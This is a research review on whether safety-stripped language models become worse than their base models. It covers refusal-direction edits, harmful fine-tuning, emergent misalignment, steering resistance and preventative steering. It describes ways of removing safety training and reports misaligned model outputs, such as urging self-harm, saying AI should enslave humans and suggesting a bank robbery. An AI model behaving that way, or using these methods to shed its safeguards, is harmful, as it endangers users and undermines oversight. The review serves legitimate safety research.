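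The difference was already measurable before the relearning began. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety scores were back at the baseline and measured how probable the original safe answers still were. For Gemma-2-2B, averaging over three runs and converting the results to a typical probability per token gives these figures:

| Steps of safe training before the reversal | Typical probability per token of the safe answers |
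|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25% |
| 128 | 32% |
| 256 | 33% |
| 512 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 35% |

The reversed models had also trained on unsafe answers to similar requests, which may have made them better at predicting any text on those subjects. This could explain some of the jump from 25% to 32%, but it is a less convincing explanation for the continued rise with longer safe training.

A model can therefore return to the base model's behaviour without recovering all of the base model's predictions. The two-force theory allows for this because a model's safety score depends only on the total probability of safe answers. Unsafe training can return that total to its old value but leave a different distribution of probability within each group of answers. When safe training resumes, the new distribution strengthens the driving force.

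Drug rebound requires a lasting change that opposes the treatment, whereas the change Huang and colleagues found favours the earlier training. It makes safety easier to restore in a model stripped of its safety training. But if someone trains a model to be harmful and then corrects it, the same change lets a few steps of harmful training bring the harmful behaviour back.

### Recovering a behaviour without undoing the change

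Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found a similar gap between a model's behaviour and its internal state. They took five aligned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and suppressed refusal by editing the parameters directly. The edit was

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

where W is a set of parameters that feeds into the model's internal activity and d is the refusal direction. It removes whatever part of W's output lies along that direction. For two of the models, the researchers removed only some of it, by an amount that varied from layer to layer.

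They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general collection of questions and answers. About 0.1% of the answers were refusals. As a control, they gave the original models the same training.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edited, then fine-tuned | Original, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 96% |
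| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 79% |

The figures are the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. On average, fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour. The edit here had suppressed refusal, so undoing it made the models safer. The paper uses "base" to mean the aligned model before the edit, not a model fresh from pretraining.

The SOLAR results show why the control matters. Fine-tuning raised the edited model's refusal rate from 4% to 62%, and raised the unedited model's rate from 60% to 79%. Compared with the fine-tuned unedited model, the edited model had recovered only part of the way. Comparing its 62% with the original 60% alone might suggest a small rebound.

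Fine-tuning undid almost none of the edit. Across all 20 runs, including some that altered the length of answers instead of refusal, it restored an average of 0.4% of what the edit had removed. In the five runs shown above, the average was about 1% and the highest was 1.9%. Fine-tuning changed the parameters more along the edited direction than along random directions, but the changes had little in common with the pattern the edit had removed.

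The models must have regained refusal by some other route. Glass and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have drawn on refusal mechanisms that the edit left intact, but they did not identify the route or check whether removing the same direction again would suppress the recovered refusals.

Recovery depended heavily on the training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the edited models still refused only 7% of harmful requests. That training penalised harmful answers but gave the models no written refusals to copy. The result shows that further training doesn't always restore a suppressed behaviour. Because the data and settings also differed, it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is generally less likely to restore one.

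### Elasticity or ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts whichever parameters reduce the current penalty, including those the old skill depended on. A model could lose its safety training this way without any special pull towards its base model.

Both explanations predict that safety will decline when someone trains a model on conflicting data. They differ on other points:

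| Test | Elasticity | Catastrophic forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Training on harmless data | The model moves towards its base model | The model moves wherever the new data take it |
| More pretraining, same safety data | Safety declines faster | No particular change |
| Safety score back at the base model's level | Little trace of safety training is left | Traces can remain and speed up relearning |
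| Same safety data, learned at a different stage | No difference | Data learned earlier or later may be lost at different rates |

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* provides some evidence about which way a model moves during further training. The researchers fine-tuned aligned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either those that would change the model most or those that would change it moderately. They measured the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from its base version and from its aligned version.

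| Model | Examples chosen | Divergence from base model | Divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest effect | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate effect | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest effect | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate effect | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both cases, the examples with the largest effect left the model further from its aligned version and closer to its base version. Elasticity predicts this, but forgetting might too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that the examples with the largest effect were mostly short-answer tasks, which clashed with the aligned models' wordier style. If base models also tend to give short answers, learning to be brief would bring a model closer to its base version even without elasticity.

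The researchers looked for such a pull in the parameters themselves. They measured whether training pushed the parameters that alignment had changed most back towards their pretrained values. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the similarity was 0.119 for the examples with the largest effect and 0.104 for those with a moderate effect, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. In part of Llama's last layer, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers showed no difference between the two groups. By this measure, any pull towards the base model is weak.

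The results of Glass and colleagues fit forgetting better than elasticity. Refusal comes mostly from safety training, so a pull towards pretrained behaviour would not obviously restore it, but learning from the refusals in the new data could. But elasticity is a theory about datasets, and it makes no clear prediction about a direct edit to the parameters.

The effect of the amount of pretraining is the strongest evidence for elasticity, because forgetting would not explain it. The TinyLlama results are consistent with elasticity, as long as the copies with more pretraining were not simply faster learners. Researchers could check this by teaching each copy the same unrelated skill and comparing how quickly they learn it.

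The traces of earlier training fit forgetting better than elasticity. In simple mathematical models of forgetting, new training doesn't change the parts of the old solution that the new data don't test, and these parts make relearning faster. Huang and colleagues regard the traces they found as the language-model equivalent of these unchanged parts. They consider the traces compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards the base model can't explain why the traces grow with the length of the safety training.

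Changing the order of training would be a more direct test. A developer could mix safety examples into one model's pretraining data and train another model on the same examples after pretraining. The elasticity theorem depends only on the amounts of data, so it predicts that later fine-tuning will affect both models equally. If one model keeps its safety much longer, the theorem leaves out an important factor.

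Neither explanation implies that a model will normally end up worse than its base model. Under elasticity, the pull toward pretrained behaviour weakens as the model gets closer to it. Forgetting doesn't move the model toward any particular behaviour, so where it ends up depends mainly on the new data, not on how much safety training it had.

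## When is a stripped model worse than its base model?

A stripped model can end up worse than its base model in four known ways, most of which don't involve a reaction against safety training. Stripping can remove the base model's own tendency to refuse, along with the refusals that safety training added. Training as an assistant makes a model more useful, so it can do more harm even if it refuses just as often. The training that strips a model can also push it towards harmful behaviour. Finally, safety training gives a model information about what is harmful, which someone can misuse.

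### Restraint in base models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests, although its appendix showed that the internal signal behind refusal already appears when base models process such requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues then gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and their assistant versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the assistants refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

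Text collected after November 2022 may include refusals written by ChatGPT, in addition to those found in ordinary writing. ChatGPT's refusals can't fully explain why the models refuse, because LLaMA 1, one of the three, was trained almost entirely on older text and still refused about half of the harmful requests.

Developers can also deliberately build refusals into pretraining, so that the base model has already had a kind of safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text lowered the success rate of attacks on base models from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version of the method and 1.01% with another.

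How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the prompt. The discussion below *Base LLMs refuse too* reports a test in which Pythia, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests after a plain prompt. It refused all of them when the prompt described a polite and helpful assistant, though in many of those refusals it essentially claimed not to understand. A stripped model that refused 40% would look safer than its base model under the first prompt and more dangerous under the second. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompt for both models, or several prompts.

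### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p. The log-odds are

L = ln[p / (1 − p)]

which is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when p is 90%. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences can simply be added together, at least as an approximation. Let the pull towards a harmful answer be 2, the base model's own restraint 1.5 and the restraint from safety training 4.

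| Model | Calculation | Log-odds | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Aligned model | 2 − 1.5 − 4 | −3.5 | 3% |
| Only the added restraint removed | 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| All restraint removed | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Removing only what safety training added returns the model to the base model's 62%, which is reversion. The figure rises to 88% when all restraint is removed, including the base model's own, even though nothing in the model has become more harmful.

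The overshoot depends on how much restraint the base model had. If its restraint were 3.5 instead of 1.5, the base model would give harmful answers only 18% of the time, but a model without any restraint would still give them 88% of the time. The gap would grow from 26 percentage points to 70. Adding restraint to the base model can therefore widen the gap between it and a stripped model, even though the stripped model is no more harmful than before.

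More safety training has no such effect. Raising the added restraint from 4 to 6 makes the aligned model safer, but the final figure stays at 88%. In the earlier drug model, by contrast, longer treatment led to a larger rebound.

### How much restraint there is to lose

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched off components behind base models' own refusals, less than 1% of each model, and counted harmful answers to a standard set of requests. The last column converts the change in harmful answers to log-odds.

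| Base model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 2.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% | 2.3 |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components had a much smaller effect. The restraint in these base models was therefore larger than the 1.5 in the worked example, and the final rates were close to the 88% there. The figures may overstate the restraint somewhat, because Yu and colleagues chose the components partly by how readily the model complied without them.

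These were base models, so the experiment shows how much restraint a model could lose, but not whether stripping an aligned model removes it. That depends on whether the base model's refusals share a mechanism with those added by assistant training. Kissane and colleagues found that the same internal direction controlled refusal before and after assistant training in two of the three model families they tested. Removing it from those base models almost eliminated their refusals. An attack on that direction in the aligned model would probably remove both kinds of restraint.

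In LLaMA 1, by contrast, removing the direction had little effect on refusals in the base model, though it did reduce them in the assistant version. The refusal mechanism may also change during safety training. When Yu and colleagues followed one model through the early part of this training, the overlap between the refusal components at successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. But separate searches of the same model found sets of components that overlapped by only 26%, and each set could produce refusals by itself.

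Comparing two experiments suggests that stripping makes a model worse than its base model. After Glass and colleagues edited the aligned version of Llama-3-8B, it refused 4% of harmful requests, while the base version refused 48% in one of Yu and colleagues' tests. But the two experiments used different requests and scoring, and a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer.

Stripping a model doesn't always remove the base model's restraint either. When Huang and colleagues used harmful fine-tuning instead of a direct edit, safety returned to about the baseline. Perhaps fine-tuning mostly undoes recent training, while an edit to a shared mechanism removes everything that depends on it. None of the experiments described here compared the two methods on this point.

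### Greater usefulness

A stripped model can also do more harm than its base model because it is better at answering questions. Suppose the two models are equally willing to help, and each tries to answer 62 out of 100 harmful requests. If 20% of the base model's answers would work and 60% of the stripped model's would, the base model gives about 12 working answers and the stripped model gives about 37, three times as many.

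Some base models are poor at answering anything. Pythia often produced nonsense in the test above, and LLaMA 1 sometimes repeated the instruction. Most of the difference between such a model and a stripped assistant could come from the assistant training. Researchers can measure that part by testing a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If the stripped model does no more harm than the helpful-only model, its safety training hasn't made it worse.

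This matters only if the stripped model stays useful, and some ways of disabling refusal make it less useful. For *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) disabled refusal in six models, once by further training and once by editing their parameters. The last two columns show the average relative loss across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

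| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals after training | Refusals after editing | Ability lost after training | Ability lost after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
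| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning version | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Further training also made the models less accurate. On a test of common misconceptions, their error rate rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 3.6 after editing. When they summarised long conversations, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by 41.2 points after training but fell by 1.7 after editing.

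A stripped model can therefore be more willing to answer and also worse at it. The results don't show whether any of the six was worse than its base model, because Halloran compared each with the original model as it was before refusal was disabled. The paper calls these originals "base" models, but all except one were clearly aligned models. The exception is listed as Qwen2.5-14B, which is the name of a base model. If that label is right, a base model refused four fifths of harmful requests, and stripping took it far below its starting level.

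Other tests have the same limitation. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* helps developers measure what a model can do once its safeguards are gone, but it is designed for chat models and would need changes to test base models.

### Training that pushes a model towards harm

The training that strips a model can also teach it to behave badly. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an aligned OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that such models encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. It also reports that experts surveyed beforehand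 by Betley and colleagues had not expected this behaviour.

The control experiments help show what caused this. Training on secure code did not make the model malicious, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security lesson. The model apparently became malicious because of what the flawed code implied about the assistant writing it. This finding is related to a training method called inoculation prompting.

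The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with incorrect advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

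To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. A feature they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training had apparently made the model more likely to act like a kind of character it learned about in pretraining.

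In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features that caused misalignment and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

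### Does it also happen in base models?

If harmful training pushes a model past neutral, it should affect a base model too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this in part of *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a study of 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete neutral sentences, which base models can do as easily as assistants. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described violent revenge.

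An automated judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one in two runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Type | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aligned | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | Aligned | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Aligned | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
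| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models did not show the effect. Both base models in the table became significantly more misaligned in one run out of two, which is modest evidence that harmful training can make a model worse than it was before. The comparison is with a copy trained on secure code, so ordinary damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference.

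The aligned version of DeepSeek fell about twice as far as the base version. Across all the models, those that started more aligned tended to fall further (correlation −0.60). These larger falls aren't evidence of rebound, because a model that starts higher can fall further without finishing lower. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the better-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

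A model can learn to write insecure code without developing emergent misalignment. The models that did develop it gained an average of 93% of the coding skill before any significant misalignment appeared, so stopping training early often avoided the problem. In the second run, the aligned DeepSeek model was still free of significant misalignment at step 8 of 40, and the base version at step 36. The aligned model may have had more restraint to lose early on, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell.

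Only the two largest aligned models, with more than 200 billion parameters each, became misaligned in both runs. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. In that study, "base" means each model before this fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the models ended up less aligned than their pretrained versions.

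### Measuring emergent misalignment

Whether a model seems worse than its base model can depend on which questions it is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original study, by Betley and colleagues, the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual rates also depend on the judge and its thresholds, and can reflect lost ability as well as misalignment. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

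A low misalignment score can also hide remaining misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that training such models on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour reduced misalignment on the standard questions to 0.1%. But this training had counteracted the harmful tendency without removing it, since some misaligned answers returned when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

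### Is emergent misalignment just lowered inhibition?

Some researchers think that training a model on insecure code only weakens the earlier training that held its harmful tendencies back, rather than pushing it towards harm. On this view, the misaligned model is returning to its base model's behaviour. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, tested this idea on three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after training on insecure code.

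One test measured the probability each version assigned to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The aligned version assigned it a much lower probability than the base and misaligned versions, which were similar to each other. Giordani also examined internal activity along the direction that separates the aligned model from its base model. In early layers, the misaligned model's activity resembled the aligned model's, but in later layers it moved towards the base model's.

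Both results support reversion more than rebound. However, a model can assign a fairly high probability to a harmful sentence without often producing it. The internal measurement also tracked only movement along the line between the aligned and base models, so a change in another direction, such as towards the persona of a villain, could have gone unnoticed.

The strongest objection is that models without safety training also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, which came from a few narrow areas, such as its replies to vulnerable users. After training on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. Losing safety training can't explain this change, because the model never had any. In a separate experiment with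 reinforcement learning, helpful-only models became more misaligned than safety-trained ones.

One possible reply is that a helpful-only model still has inhibitions. It has learned to be an assistant, and fine-tuning might weaken that role. Dupré la Tour tested this in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) by examining the features that fine-tuning on bad advice weakened. Several related to giving advice and answering questions. Strengthening the most important one reduced misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model.

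Weakening these assistant features in the original GPT-4o, however, often caused little misalignment, while strengthening the features for harmful personas did make the model misaligned. The assistant features seem to protect the model, but losing that protection isn't usually enough to make it malicious. Emergent misalignment therefore comes partly from lowered inhibition and partly from an active push towards harm.

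A comparison of four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that models that become misaligned have not simply returned to their pretrained behaviour. The four had different pretraining data, and one had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after training on bad advice, and their answers were about equally extreme. If each had only returned to its pretrained behaviour, the one that had seen the extra examples should have ended up safer than the others.

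*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that forgetting may also contribute. Forgetting can weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 138 runs of fine-tuning aligned models on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. But the secure-code controls show that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually make models volunteer malicious ideas, which is different from complying with harmful requests.

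### What safety training teaches about harm

A model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse reliably, and safety training may make it better at this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found signs of this in the parameters responsible for harmful answers. Removing some of those parameters reduced harmful output by 92.2% in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 47.5% in the base version for a similar loss of general ability. Safety training had apparently concentrated information about harmful answers in a smaller part of the network, which in this case helped the defender by making harmful output easier to remove.

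An attacker can also use the information that safety training adds to a model to produce harmful answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emulated Disalignment*, with an average harmful rate of 37.0%, compared with 21.3% for the prompted Llama-2 base model. This is the clearest result here in which the outcome was worse than the base model on the same requests and scoring. But the attack was deliberate, so the result doesn't show that an aligned model becomes worse than its base model whenever its safeguards fail.

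A model can also retain information about which requests are harmful after it loses the tendency to refuse them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found that a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the internal activity of the aligned models it tested, and that the separation remained after harmless fine-tuning had weakened refusal. This information doesn't seem to cause harm by itself, since it can support a refusal as easily as a harmful answer.

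### Does suppressing a behaviour encourage its opposite?

An older hypothesis, from the March 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, predicts something much closer to rebound. It claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The effect is named after a video-game character, the villainous counterpart of the hero Luigi.

The essay gives three reasons. Rules usually appear in text alongside people breaking them, so a strict rule makes a violation more likely to follow. Heroes in stories tend to have opposites, and a model trained on many stories will predict one. Finally, describing a character in detail takes a lot of information, but once that is done, describing its opposite takes little more. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify a polite, honest and helpful assistant, reversing five of its traits might take five more.

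The essay also conjectures that a long conversation will eventually bring out the bad character, and that the model will then stay in it. Its reasoning is that a cruel character might pretend to be polite but a polite assistant would never say something cruel, so only a cruel remark can show which one is speaking. Its evidence is that users had seen Microsoft's Bing chatbot turn hostile but had not seen it turn friendly again.

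A comment on *The Waluigi Effect mega post*, which is a copy of the essay on another site, challenges this argument with an example. One source always produces 0, another produces 0 or 1 at random, and a predictor starts by considering the two equally likely. A single 1 rules out the first source, but every 0 makes that source more likely. Its probability rises to 67% after one 0 and 99.9% after ten.

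If an ideal predictor generates the sequence from its own predictions, it will settle on the all-zero source half the time, which matches the probability it assigned to that source at the start. Similarly, each polite reply is evidence against a character that is sometimes cruel. The only exception is a character that pretends perfectly, and that character would never make the cruel remark. Real models aren't ideal predictors, so hostile conversations may still persist, but the argument doesn't show that they have to.

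*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* treats this conjecture as separate from the main claim, which could be true even if long conversations don't turn bad. The strongest objection to the main claim is Wang and colleagues' comparison of safety-trained and helpful-only models. If suppressing harmful behaviour made it easier to bring out, the safety-trained models should have become more misaligned than the helpful-only ones. They became about equally misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, and less misaligned after reinforcement learning. Vetter and colleagues' search suggests that models already learn villainous characters in pretraining, so suppression isn't needed to create them.

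The essay may still be partly right about information. A model that represents kindness well probably represents cruelty well too, which could make it easier to switch the model from one to the other. But any such ease would come from the model's understanding of both, whether or not anyone had trained it to suppress cruelty.

According to a 2026 hypothesis, safety training is like suppressing the immune system. On this view, an immune system becomes safer by learning to recognise and respond to threats, and suppressing its response leaves the body more vulnerable. Similarly, training a model to avoid harmful behaviour would leave the behaviour dormant and disconnected from anything that could recognise it. The proposed alternative is to train models on examples that pair harmful patterns with recognition of what is wrong with them.

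The main problem with the analogy is that safety training doesn't seem to stop models from recognising harm. The classifier described above could separate harmful from harmless requests in aligned models almost perfectly. Refusal also depends on some recognition of harm, so training a model to refuse is closer to training an immune response than to suppressing one. The proposed training might still work, but the analogy isn't evidence that it will. The proposal is presented as an untested hypothesis, with suggested experiments that could disprove it.

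### Which of these causes resemble drug rebound?

Drug rebound depends on a lasting adaptation that opposes the drug. A model that loses its base model's own restraint can end up worse than the base model, much as a patient who stops clonidine can end up worse than before treatment. But clonidine weakens the body's natural restraint during treatment, whereas a base model's restraint may remain intact until somebody strips the model.

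A model's greater usefulness remains after its safeguard is removed, but it didn't develop as a reaction against the safeguard. Similarly, a patient who learned to lift heavier weights while taking a sedative would be stronger after stopping the drug, but that wouldn't be a rebound. Emergent misalignment is more like the effect of a new drug, because harmful training can cause it even in a model that never had a safeguard.

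Information from safety training is the closest match to the body's adaptation to a drug. Safety training creates or sharpens this information, which can remain after refusal is gone. More safety training might also add more of it, much as longer treatment can produce more adaptation. But unlike the body's adaptation, which works against the drug, this information does not work against refusal while the safeguard is in place.

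Each cause calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause of the extra harm | Could it occur without earlier safety training? | Comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the base model's restraint | Yes | The base model with its own refusals disabled |
| Greater usefulness | Yes | A helpful-only model |
| Harmful training | Yes | The base model after the same harmful training |
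| Information from safety training | Not in the same form | Models with different amounts of safety training |

If an excess remained after the first three comparisons and grew with the amount of safety training, that would be good evidence of something like drug rebound. Huang and colleagues found evidence against such a rebound under harmful fine-tuning, but they didn't test what happens after a direct edit.

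## Do models adapt to an opposing force, and can that be put to use?

A language model adapts to an opposing influence only if training changes its parameters while the influence is present. Adding a filter or a steering vector to a finished model does not change its parameters, so removing the addition restores exactly the earlier model. During training, the parameters adjust to the influence, and the adjustment remains after the influence stops. Two safety methods use this by supplying a bad trait during training and then withdrawing it. Both make the model show less of the trait afterwards, but the trait can return when a prompt resembles the training conditions.

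### Safeguards added to a finished model

Steering replaces a model's internal activity h at some layer with

h + εv

where v is the direction for a trait and ε sets the strength. A negative ε weakens the trait. The parameters that produce h stay the same, so setting ε back to zero gives h again exactly, whether the vector was there for a minute or a year. In the worked example about drugs, this is the case where g is zero. No tolerance develops, and stopping causes no rebound.

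Some of the effect of steering can persist through the text of the conversation after the vector is removed. A model generates each word based on the text so far, including its own earlier words, so an answer that began under steering may continue in the same way. But this prolongs the vector's influence, whereas adaptation to a drug counteracts the drug. The effect also disappears when a new conversation starts.

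A developer can write a steering effect into a model's parameters. Glass and colleagues did this to suppress refusal, but their models recovered only after further training.

### Self-repair within a single answer

Models can compensate for damage without any change to their parameters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual sentences to complete, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer by substituting its output from other prompts, then measured how strongly each later layer supported the model's original answer.

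In the examples studied, when a component was switched off, a later attention layer increased its support for the answer, which made up for part of the loss. Some late layers that normally reduce support for the leading answer also reduced it less. It is not obvious why the model's training produced this compensation, since that training never involved switching components off at random.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

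self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right word's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's own contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word. Perhaps 30% of it came from a rescaling step. Models rescale their internal activity to a standard size, so removing one part increases the effect of the rest.

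Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, and the model predicted the right word better without the head. This apparent overshoot ends as soon as the head is restored. In the feedback models of tolerance, rebound requires a moderator that lags behind the response. Self-repair has no such lag, because the model recomputes everything for each new word.

Self-repair complicates the search for safety mechanisms. If a researcher disables one component behind refusal and the model still refuses, that component may have played a large role before others compensated for its loss.

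### Resistance to steering

Some models can also recover from steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated subject. They made the steering strong enough that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

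When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of all its answers improved as a result. The four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, 7,892 answers contained no restarts.

McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 internal features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching these features off cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off comparable random features caused no reduction.

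The model may not need to detect the steering itself to restart, since reading the irrelevant text was enough. When the researchers gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% under steering.

Reading relevant text only partly explains how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, while the steering is still active. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from some internal mechanism.

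This resistance to steering is not lasting adaptation, since the model's parameters never changed, but it could still weaken a safeguard that relies on steering. Telling the model to get back on track if it strayed raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, so a user might be able to increase resistance by asking. However, McKenzie and colleagues steered towards harmless subjects and did not test whether models also resist steering meant to keep them safe.

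### Supplying a bad trait during training

Steering can have a lasting effect if it is applied during training. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced a method called preventative steering. The developer computes a vector for a trait by taking the model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. The developer adds this vector throughout fine-tuning on data that might teach the trait, then removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during fine-tuning, the model has less of it to learn through changes to its parameters.

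A simplified model shows what should happen. Let w be the level of the trait that the parameters produce, s the level that the vector supplies and T the level in the training data. Training closes the gap between w + s and T:

dw/dt = k(T − s − w)

Here k sets the speed of learning. With enough training, w settles at T − s and stays there after the vector is removed. Suppose the original model has a level of 20.

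| Training data | Level in the data (T) | Level supplied (s) | Level after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Harmful | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Harmful | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 15 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the trait ends up below its original level, a rebound in the direction the developer wants. This matches the drug example with g equal to 1, except that a model's parameters don't drift back after withdrawal, so the new level lasts until someone trains the model again.

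Real training follows this pattern only in part. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an aligned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,681 examples of malicious advice. An automated judge then scored its answers for evil intent from 0 to 100. The original model scored close to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 91.7. With preventative steering, the score was 33.3 at moderate strength and 2.8 at high strength.

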